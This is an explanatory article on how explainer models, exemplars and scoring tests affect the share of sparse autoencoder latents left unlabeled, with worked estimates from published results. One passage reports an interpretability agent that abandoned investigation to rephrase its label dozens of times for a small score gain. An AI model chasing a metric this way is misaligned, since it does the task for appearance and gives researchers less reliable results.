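# How explainer models and scoring protocols change the share of sparse autoencoder latents left unlabeled

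## What it means for a latent to be left unlabeled

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person might be able to name. Each part is called a latent. A single autoencoder can have thousands or millions of latents, and training doesn't name them. Researchers use other language models to do that, a practice called automated interpretability. One model, the explainer, is given texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share, called the label. A scorer, which may be the same model or another, then tests how good the label is. Some latents always end up without an acceptable label, and the fraction that do is the unlabeled share. It depends on the autoencoder, but also on the explainer, the texts the explainer is given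 and the test its labels have to pass.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers, called an activation vector, which every layer updates. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several largely unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is that a model holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this overlap by rewriting each activation vector as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero.

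Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a baseline version that comes down to two formulas, the first of which applies to each latent $i$ separately:

$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, subtracts a learned offset $b$, multiplies each entry by the latent's corresponding weight in $w_i$, sums the results and adds a second offset, $c_i$. A step called ReLU then sets any negative total to zero. The result, $z_i$, is the activation of latent $i$ on that token. The activations of all $n$ latents form the vector $z$, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds $x$ as a sum of fixed directions in the model's activation space, one direction $v_i$ per latent,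 each weighted by that latent's activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an autoencoder with a $d$ of 3,584 and an $n$ of 16,384. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

Training minimizes $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, so that only a few latents are on at once. (A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.) The loss does not measure whether anyone can say in a sentence what turns a latent on. That is a decent reason to prefer the word "latent" to "feature", which many papers use for the same thing but which suggests that the latent represents a property of something.

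So someone has to work out what a latent means afterwards, from examples. In two cases from Kim and colleagues, a latent active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably tracks mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably tracks misspellings. Doing this by hand is too slow for large autoencoders. The three experts in their study needed 45 to 56 seconds per latent just to judge whether ready-made labels fit. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents each. At 45 seconds per latent, checking the labels for one of these autoencoders would take a person more than six working years.

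### From activations to a score

The practice of generating an explanation and then testing it comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read excerpts together with a neuron's activations and write an explanation. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the company ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and over 1,000 of them got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. If a label required a score of 0.8, more than 99 percent of the neurons would count as unlabeled.

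Researchers expected sparse autoencoders to produce units that were easier to describe, so they began applying the explain-and-score loop to them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of the loop that much later work copies or adapts. They illustrate it with a latent that responds to words about going back.

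The pipeline first runs the language model over text, in this case 10 million tokens of web data, and records where each latent is active. The example latent is active in "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". It is inactive on a passage about frozen pizzas and snacks, and on nearly all other text.

Next the pipeline picks the exemplars, which are the excerpts given to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues use 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each. Delimiters mark the active tokens, and the strength of each activation is listed after the excerpt. Their explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Its explanation for the example latent was that the marked words are prepositions and verbs of "directional movement or change", often with the sense of a return or reversal.

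The scorer then receives this label and a new set of unmarked excerpts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The illustration has five excerpts: "We needed to go back-to", "The term 'regression' was", "game species were driven", one that mentions a baritone and one about students entering. The scorer outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. If the latent is active in only the first three, all five predictions are correct. In their experiments, Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per latent. This kind of test is one of several in use.

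Deciding whether a latent counts as interpretable requires a threshold on its score. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, counts a latent as interpretable if its accuracy is at least 0.5 on a test where guessing would give 0.20.

The label for the "going back" latent would presumably meet most passing thresholds, but it is not very good. The excerpts in the illustration are about returning or retreating, while the label covers directional movement and change in general. "Prices rose sharply" ought to count under that label, and arguably so should the example of students entering, which the scorer rejected. In a 2024 post on an earlier version of the same pipeline, the research group EleutherAI suggests thinking of a label as a classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow.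 Suppose a latent is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it matches many other texts as well as every activating one. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses half of the pattern. Tests differ in how heavily they penalize each mistake, so the same label can pass one test and fail another.

### The unlabeled share as a function of the pipeline

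Written out, the unlabeled share is

$$U(E, X, F, S, C) = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in N : s_i(E, X, F, S, C) < t \,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

where $N$ is the set of latents that the researchers count, $s_i$ is the score of the label for latent $i$, and $t$ is the pass mark. The score depends on the explainer $E$, the exemplars $X$, the form $F$ that a label may take (a phrase of a few words, say, or a full sentence), the scorer $S$ along with its test, and the corpus $C$. If the explainer declines to write a label, $s_i$ counts as lower than any pass mark. The corpus does more work here than the notation lets on, because it supplies the exemplars and the test excerpts and also decides which latents are active often enough to enter $N$ in the first place.

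Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the autoencoder's design did, for both language models and all four kinds of score they tried. A bare statement that 30 percent of an autoencoder's latents are uninterpretable therefore omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the figure.

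It also leaves out how the latents came to be unlabeled. Some never reach the explainer. A latent can be dead, which Gao and colleagues define as not having activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died in their experiments, but they reduced this to 7 percent in their 16-million-latent autoencoder. Other latents are alive but rarely activate. Paulo and colleagues studied autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that, on average, 15 percent of the latents in a layer never activated in a 10-million-token sample. Including those, 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, the two figures fell to 1 percent and 15 percent for the same latents. Some researchers also exclude latents on purpose. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text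 by diffusion, evaluates at most 1,000 latents per autoencoder and skips any with an estimated activation count below 15.

Other latents reach an explainer that declines to label them. Zhuo and colleagues let their explainer, GPT-5.5, answer "Uninterpretable" when neither the excerpts nor the tokens that the latent promotes show a consistent pattern, and they tell it in the prompt that "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention." This option can raise the unlabeled share before any label is scored. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use does not offer it. The last line of the response must be an interpretation, so a latent with no visible pattern still gets a label, and only a low score can rule that label out. Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to produce a poorly scoring label when a latent has no simple description.

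The unlabeled share depends on which latents are counted. In a hypothetical autoencoder with 1,000 latents, 150 are never active on the corpus, the explainer declines to label another 50, and 200 more receive labels that score below the pass mark. The unlabeled share is 40 percent (400 of 1,000) if all latents are counted, 29 percent (250 of 850) if the inactive ones are excluded, and 25 percent (200 of 800) if only latents that received a label are counted.

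### Missed patterns and missing patterns

When a label scores badly, the labeler (the explainer together with its prompt, its exemplars and the required form of the label) may have missed a pattern, or there may be no pattern to find. OpenAI raised both possibilities for neurons in 2023. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, so a better labeler might have written better ones. But a neuron's behavior might be too complex to describe briefly, or the neuron might represent a concept that humans have no word for.

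Explainer models sometimes clearly miss a pattern. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the labels that Delphi, the software of Paulo and colleagues, produced for 50 latents of a smaller Gemma model. One label referred to "short substrings", but the latent was active on tokens that end in the letter u. That pattern takes only five or six words to state, but current models are poor at spotting letter patterns from a handful of excerpts. In all, 19 of the 50 labels failed the review, for reasons that ranged from being too broad to being unreadable.

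It is harder to show that a latent lacks a pattern than that it has one. Kim and colleagues had three experts sort the 16,384 latents of one autoencoder by what, if anything, had gone wrong. The experts counted 45 to 51 percent as well explained and attributed most of the failures to latents that activate on unrelated texts. If so, most of the failures come from the autoencoder. The evidence is limited, though, because each expert assigned only around 100 latents to a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

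On paper, at least, one can make the distinction exact. Hold the label form, the test and the pass mark fixed, and imagine trying every label that the form allows. Some latents would still fail:

$$U_{\min} = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in N : \max_{\ell \in F} s_i(\ell) < t \,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $s_i(\ell)$ is the score that label $\ell$ would earn for latent $i$. No change of explainer or exemplars can reduce the unlabeled share $U$ below $U_{\min}$, so a better choice of them can lower it by at most $U - U_{\min}$.

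A label of unlimited length could list every text that activates a latent, so any latent could be labeled. "No describable pattern" therefore has to mean no pattern that can be described within the allowed length. Whether a latent can be labeled also depends on what the label may describe. EleutherAI describes a latent in Pythia, a small open language model, that activates on function words and punctuation marks with no visible connection, but promotes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" in the model's output. This latent could be labeled "promotes feminine pronouns" if the labeler may describe the output, but a labeler restricted to the input text will find no pattern.

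Nobody can search through all possible labels, so $U_{\min}$ cannot be determined, and a new labeler's success is stronger evidence about it than a failure. If the new labeler writes a passing label for a latent that older ones failed to label, the fault lay with the older labelers, provided the new label deserved to pass. If the new labeler also fails, the latent may have no pattern, or a later attempt may still find one. Parkhamchuk and Payne faced this ambiguity when their more elaborate labeler scored no better than Delphi. Either their system was not good enough, or the scores had reached a ceiling that no labeler could raise.

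The two readings require different fixes. Better prompts and stronger explainers don't help with a latent that has no pattern, and Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the autoencoder in that case. Retraining is unnecessary if the latent had a pattern all along. The important question is therefore how much the unlabeled share falls as explainers, exemplars, label forms and tests improve.

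## How the strength of the explainer model changes labels

The explainer is the easiest part of the labeler to replace, because a researcher can send the same prompt and exemplars to a stronger model and score the new labels the same way. The simplest explainers read the exemplars once and write a label, without running experiments or being trained for the task.

Stronger explainer models have tended to write better labels since the early work on neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues got their highest scores with GPT-4 as the explainer, according to *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). EleutherAI reported the same tendency for GPT-2 latents in its 2024 post. Models labeled 350 of the latents, and one of the researchers labeled 35. Open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

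### Three models and a human

Paulo and colleagues later published enough detail to estimate how the choice of explainer changes the unlabeled share. They collected labels from two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human, and ran several tests on all of them, including detection, fuzzing and simulation. Detection is the test from the "going back" example. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones on which the latent is active. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either of these tests. Simulation is the token-by-token test of Bills and colleagues.

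The table gives the median score for each explainer, with the 25th and 75th percentiles in parentheses.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.26 (0.23–0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) |
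| Human | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.36 (0.32–0.39) |
| Random label | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | −0.02 (−0.02–0.00) |

The models' fuzzing and detection scores come from a test set of more than 500 latents. The human labeled only 100 latents, and the simulation scores cover only 100 for each explainer.

On fuzzing and detection, the 70B model, Claude and the human score practically the same, and the 8B model scores 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Even this small gap can change the share of latents left unlabeled, because many labels score close to the pass mark.

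Suppose the pass mark is a fuzzing score of 0.70. Half of the 8B model's labels fail, because 0.70 is their median. For the 70B model, 25 percent of labels score below 0.67 and 50 percent score below 0.76. If the scores between those two points are evenly spread, the share that fails is

$$25\% + 25\% \times \frac{0.70 - 0.67}{0.76 - 0.67} \approx 33\%$$

The larger explainer cuts the unlabeled share from about 50 percent to about a third. These estimates are calculated from the published quartiles; Paulo and colleagues do not set a pass mark in this comparison. The same method gives the following shares for the other explainers and for two other pass marks.

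| Explainer | Fuzzing below 0.70 | Fuzzing below 0.80 | Detection below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 60% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 64% | 38% |
| Human | 36% | 63% | 40% |

Moving from the 8B to the 70B explainer changes the share by 17 percentage points in the first column, 13 in the second and 9 in the third. Differences among the other three explainers are too small to mean much. With 100 latents, sampling error alone is about 5 points on a share near one third, and rounding in the published quartiles adds another point or two.

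Taken at face value, the first column implies that at least a third of the latents the 8B model left unlabeled (17 of every 50) had a pattern that a better explainer could describe.

The human clearly outscores Claude on simulation, 0.36 to 0.30, but these scores are harder to use. Their quartiles are strangely close together for scores that should vary from latent to latent. In the same appendix, Paulo and colleagues discuss individual latents with simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. The published ranges may describe something narrower than the spread among latents, such as the uncertainty of the median. If so, a share of unlabeled latents calculated from them would be wrong.

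### The 8B figures appear twice

The row that the worked example starts from also has a problem. Paulo and colleagues made a second comparison, which keeps the labels the same and changes the scorer. Its fuzzing and detection medians and quartiles for Llama 8B are identical to those in the explainer comparison.

The 70B rows match as well, but that is expected. The 70B model was the usual choice for both roles, so one run can serve in both comparisons. The 8B rows should come from two different runs, one with a small explainer and a large scorer and one the other way round. It would be quite a coincidence if those runs agreed on all six figures. (The simulation medians also agree, at 0.26, but the quartiles differ slightly.)

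Neither the paper nor EleutherAI's earlier post explains the overlap. In the main text, Paulo and colleagues cite the scorer table to support their claim about explainers. Someone may have copied a row into the wrong table, or the 8B model may have been both explainer and scorer in a single run. If it was both, the 17-point drop combines the effects of a better explainer and a better scorer, and the explainer's effect is smaller than it looks. If the row belongs only to the scorer comparison, the paper has no fuzzing or detection result for an 8B explainer.

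The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, since Puri and colleagues also found that larger explainers do better when the scorer is kept fixed. But the improvement they found was modest. Average clarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 with an 8B Llama to 0.54 with a 70B one. Clarity isn't comparable with a fuzzing score, but the small gap is a reason to treat 17 points as a rough figure, and perhaps a high one.

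### Do the gains level off?

Paulo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off, because Claude's labels scored about the same as the 70B model's. This is weak evidence for a plateau, since the two models may just be about equally good at this task. If the benefit does level off, about a third of latents would stay below a fuzzing score of 0.70 however good the explainer became, and any further progress would have to come from the exemplars, the label form, the test or the autoencoder.

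Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompts for Llama, and they concede that Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. The choice of prompt could easily matter. When Puri and colleagues put 20 worked examples into the explainer's prompt instead of none, average clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as when they replaced a 70B Llama with GPT-4o (0.54 to 0.61).

A fixed scorer can also hide an improvement, because a better label raises the score only if the scorer can use it and the test excerpts include cases where the better and worse labels give different answers. For the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a strong explainer might describe the pattern exactly, while a weak one writes "the word stop". If few non-activating excerpts contain "stop", both labels will get nearly the same detection score.

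The human's simulation scores are also evidence against a plateau. The human's labels scored higher than Claude's, so if the same scorer handled all the labels, as the comparison seems to intend, better labels than Claude's were possible and the scorer could give them higher scores. However, the sample is small, and the human had no such lead on fuzzing and detection.

Puri and colleagues provide a better test of the claim because they tried six explainers, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, with GPT-4o mini as the scorer. Clarity measures how reliably the latent is more active on new texts that the scorer writes to fit the label than on ordinary text. Purity measures whether the latent's strong activations fall only on text that fits the label.

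| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Average scores rise most between the 1B explainer and the next larger model. Part of that gain has little to do with understanding latents, because the 1B model often failed to follow the required response format. Further increases in size bring smaller gains, which continue beyond 70B. These averages can't be converted into the share of latents left unlabeled because no passing score was set.

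Explainers with similar average scores can also disagree about individual latents. Van der Ben and colleagues found that Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini had similar mean detection scores as explainers but disagreed considerably over which latents scored best. In the worked example, Claude and the 70B model each leave about a third of latents unlabeled. Using both would label no more latents if they fail on the same ones, but would leave only about 11 percent unlabeled (0.33 × 0.32) if their failures were independent. The actual share is presumably in between, and some of the apparent gain would come from poor labels that pass by luck on a second try. We can't tell from the published quartiles how much the failures overlap.

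### Newer explainers

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models as baselines for its own explainer. The baseline labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Its default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, and it also offers labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the paper's measures, generative accuracy, resembles clarity. A model writes texts based on the label, and the measure tests whether these texts activate the latent. GPT-5.4 mini evaluated all the labels.

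In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy rose from 21 percent with the default labels to about 40 percent with labels from either newer model. In another layer, it rose from 28 to 49 percent. Gains for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. Puri and colleagues had found that GPT-4o mini roughly matched a 70B Llama, so these gains begin at about the explainer strength where Paulo and colleagues saw a plateau.

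One latent from Gemma 2 9B illustrates what a weaker explainer can miss. Its default label is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit that label, about a button in an HTML template, did not activate the latent. A text about the programming language Dart, based on a label from the explainer that He and colleagues trained, activated it strongly. The default label might well pass a detection test, since a scorer using it would pick out the Dart excerpts and reject most random web text. That could be why the gains from stronger explainers look larger when the test requires writing new text.

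The pattern does not hold for Gemma 2 27B. In one layer, generative accuracy was 38 percent with the default labels, 44 percent with Claude's and 35 percent with GPT-5's. In the other, it rose from 16 percent with the default labels to 19 percent with either Claude's or GPT-5's. The Gemma 2 27B autoencoder has 131,000 latents, compared with 16,000 and 32,000 for the other two subject models, and Puri and colleagues found that labels for a larger autoencoder tend to be less precise. Still, the latents themselves are unlikely to be what limited accuracy, because the trained explainer reached 54 and 27 percent on the same two layers.

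Neuronpedia's labels may not all have been generated with the same prompt and exemplars, so the newer models may account for only part of the gain in these comparisons.

Some current work still relies on older, mid-sized explainers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B to write labels, and each model tested the other's. This keeps a model from testing its own labels, but it also means that the two sets of labels differ in both explainer and scorer. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) covers recent frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but as agents that research latents.

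No published work seems to have compared how many latents a 2026 frontier model and an older one leave unlabeled when both read the same exemplars once. The results of He and colleagues suggest that the newer model would leave fewer, at least for smaller autoencoders. They don't show how many fewer, because average scores without quartiles don't reveal how many labels would reach a passing score.

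## Explainers that run experiments, trained explainers and human experts

An explainer that reads the exemplars once can't check its guess. If ten excerpts all contain "can't", the latent may be active on that word alone or on every negative contraction. An agent can test this by writing a sentence with "won't" and measuring the latent's activation. Researchers have also trained models specifically to write labels, or asked human experts to write them. These methods reduce the unlabeled share only if they produce good labels for latents that a single reading fails on, rather than just improving labels that were already passable.

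### Agents that test their own labels

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe an agent that works in a loop, with GPT-5 in every role.

1. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts on which the latent is most active and writes four candidate labels. At least one has to concern what will not activate the latent.
2. For each candidate, it writes a short text that should activate the latent if the candidate is right.
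3. The agent runs the text through the language model and the autoencoder and records the latent's activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction. It accepts a candidate after strong activations and rejects it after repeated failures. If the match is partial, it rewrites the candidate. If the result contradicts the prediction, it keeps the candidate for the moment and tries a different text.
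5. Once it has accepted or rejected every candidate, or has run out of turns, it reviews the evidence, asks for more tests if it finds gaps, and combines the accepted candidates into a final label.

The Neuronpedia label for one latent in Qwen3 4B covered English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", measured no activation for either, and narrowed the label to "can't". Other investigations changed less. A latent in Gemma 2 2B already had a label about locks in multithreaded code, and the agent found that a sentence about a door lock doesn't activate it, which was consistent with the old label.

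Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with Neuronpedia-style labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same exemplars. They used ten latents from each of four layers in three language models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the agent's labels raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but raised the simulation score only from 0.64 to 0.71.

The larger gain is on the measure closest to the agent's own routine of writing texts from its labels and discarding labels whose texts don't activate the latent. The simulation score is a more independent check. Some of the gain may also come from the form of the agent's labels, which are longer and list exceptions. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that repeated revision and a structured, multi-part label format both improved quality.

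These averages don't show how many labels went from failing to passing. In this loop, a latent could naturally be counted as unlabeled if the agent rejects every candidate, but Han and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

A larger test is less encouraging. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a model write a one-shot label and then revise it up to four times, testing each version on sentences that should and shouldn't activate the latent. They ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

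Chance alone could produce high figures like those, because the one-shot label is compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80 percent of the time. Revisions of one label resemble each other, which lowers that figure somewhat. With Gemini in one layer, the one-shot label came first 20.5 percent of the time and the four revisions came first between 17.5 and 24.5 percent of the time each, which is close to chance. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than any single revision.

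Some latents did benefit. One had the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", which omitted that the text was informal French. Every revised label mentioned the French. For another latent, labels about code and equations kept competing with labels about medical and scientific terms, and the agent flagged it as polysemantic. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, when the one-shot label still ranks first, the latent is typically poorly defined like this one, and all its labels do about equally well. However, ranking labels for the same latent doesn't show whether the best one would reach a pass mark.

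### Delphi, an agent and human experts on the same latents

The 50 Delphi labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand belong to the first latents of an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The two researchers judged them by five criteria. A label should cover most of the latent's activations, fit into a sentence or two, survive edge cases, have a clear scope, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. These are the reasons the 19 labels failed:

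| Type of failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow to match the activations | 7 |
| Describes the input, though the latent is easier to describe by what it makes the model say (an output-side latent) | 7 |
| Wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One wrong label described a latent as responding to the preposition "on", when it responds to nouns about television. One overlong label used 89 words to describe weekdays and time ranges. The reviewers' own version was "temporal information in formal event announcements".

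All four types are faults in the label. The scheme has no category for a latent without a pattern, so it can't show how much of the 38 percent failure rate comes from the autoencoder. Kim and colleagues' experts had such a category and put most failures in it. A label can also fail this review and still pass an automatic test, so the 38 percent isn't an unlabeled share in the usual sense. For example, Delphi's label for one of the output-side latents had a detection score of 85.5 percent.

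Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools for each type of failure. It can sample weak activations as well as strong ones, look up which tokens the latent promotes, amplify the latent while the model writes, score a draft label and save notes. The most useful tool tests a label on four kinds of sentences: ones that should activate the latent, ones that shouldn't, pairs that differ in a single element, and ones meant to break the label. For instance, the agent used sentences about music videos to work out that one latent tracks recorded evidence and that the word "video" isn't enough to activate it.

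In targeted runs, the agent corrected several of Delphi's mistakes, including the television one. Human interpretability experts also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia and their own experiments. The table gives mean scores in percent for the 27 latents that all three methods labeled.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
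| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

Embedding, a third automatic test, barely distinguishes the methods. The agent did no better than a single reading and cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, which would come to roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for the whole autoencoder.

### A limit of the latents or of the scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the latents themselves limit the scores. Autoencoders often split one concept among several latents or mix several concepts in one, and no single sentence fits such a latent well. Some of their results support this. The agent's scores correlate with Delphi's at 0.81, so the same latents tend to be hard for both. Scores also fall as a latent's activations spread over more tokens. The researchers measured this with token concentration, the fraction of a latent's total activation that falls on its most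 common token.

| Token concentration | Latents | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

The last column shows the highest score any label received for each latent. These scores average 85.5 across all 27 latents, less than two points above Delphi alone, so two more attempts to label each latent raised the average very little.

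But three of these four groups contain only five latents. A latent that is active mainly on one token is also easier for the scorer, so the decline may partly reflect a harder test. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest possible score.

The human results were meant to test the ceiling. Parkhamchuk and Payne read them as weak evidence for it, but I would expect a ceiling to produce the opposite pattern.

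If Delphi's labels were already as good as the latents allow, careful human labels should score about the same. They scored 16 points lower, which suggests that the gap comes from the scorer.

One latent is active on phrases such as "so far". Delphi labeled it "The phrase 'so far'", and that label had a detection score of 97.5 percent. The human label, which covered "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" as well as "to" in "to date", scored 59 percent. Any excerpt that contains "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied the human label correctly should have done nearly as well with it, unless many of the non-activating excerpts contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely.

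Another human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, was supported by manual tests but scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing, both worse than guessing.

Parkhamchuk and Payne have a plausible explanation. The strongest activations often look clean, but they make up less than 2 percent of the total, and the rest are much noisier. Human experts tried to cover the noisy activations too, which added qualifications to their labels that the scorer couldn't apply. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote all the automated labels and did all the scoring. A stronger scorer might apply qualified labels better, and testing this would only require rescoring 27 latents.

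The scorer also shaped the agent's behavior. On one latent, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times to try to gain a 2 percent improvement. It rarely amplified latents, because what it learned that way didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. In several runs it found a correct label and then revised it into a worse one. As the researchers improved its prompts, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. Its tie with Delphi is poor evidence that investigation is useless, because the agent often stopped investigating and tried to raise its score instead.

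### Explainers trained to write labels

Another way to use feedback is to train the explainer on many scored labels in advance, so that it needs no experiments for each new latent. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this on neurons in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the label with the highest simulation score for each neuron.

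On 100 neurons, the trained explainer's labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. Unlike the experts in the previous comparison, this expert could use the scorer to revise labels. But the expert wrote roughly three labels per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts, so part of the explainer's lead may come from the extra attempts.

Generating several labels for a neuron can greatly improve the best score. Five labels for one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst was about technical information and official documentation. A single attempt would probably have left this neuron unlabeled. The average gain from more attempts shrinks quickly, and Choi and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off. After the explainer was trained, the curve leveled off at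 a higher score. A plateau reached with one explainer is therefore weak evidence that better labels for the neurons, or latents, are impossible.

Later explainers don't read exemplars at all. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a latent's decoder direction $v_i$ into a language model and train the model to put it into words. They add the direction to the model's internal vectors for the last few tokens of a fixed prompt:

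$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector for a token, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of these vectors, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the insertion, normally 0.2. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the model completes it. Training changes only the layers after the insertion and uses up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers.

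In the best configuration, a judge model found that the trained model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 to 81 percent of latents, depending on the test set. The judge was lenient, accepting broader, narrower or closely associated concepts. Some of the new labels are arguably better. For a latent that is always most active on "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever".

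These results can't show whether the method would work on latents without a good label, because Meng and colleagues trained and tested it only on latents that already had one. They justify this filter with a hand check of 200 random latents from one Gemma 3 27B autoencoder. They found no coherent pattern in the top exemplars for 155 latents, a pattern but a wrong label for 22, and an accurate label for only 23. In this sample, an explainer that read the same exemplars perfectly could reduce the share without an accurate label from 88.5 to 77.5 percent at most. It is an open question whether experiments or the decoder direction would reveal a pattern in some of the 155.

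He and colleagues also insert the decoder direction. They first train their explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then add feedback from measured activations. The explainer writes six candidate labels for a latent, and another model writes four texts for each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The explainer then learns to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored at least 15 percent lower, where one exists. The preference training consists of two such rounds. It excludes latents for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation, so the explainer gets no preference training on the hardest ones.

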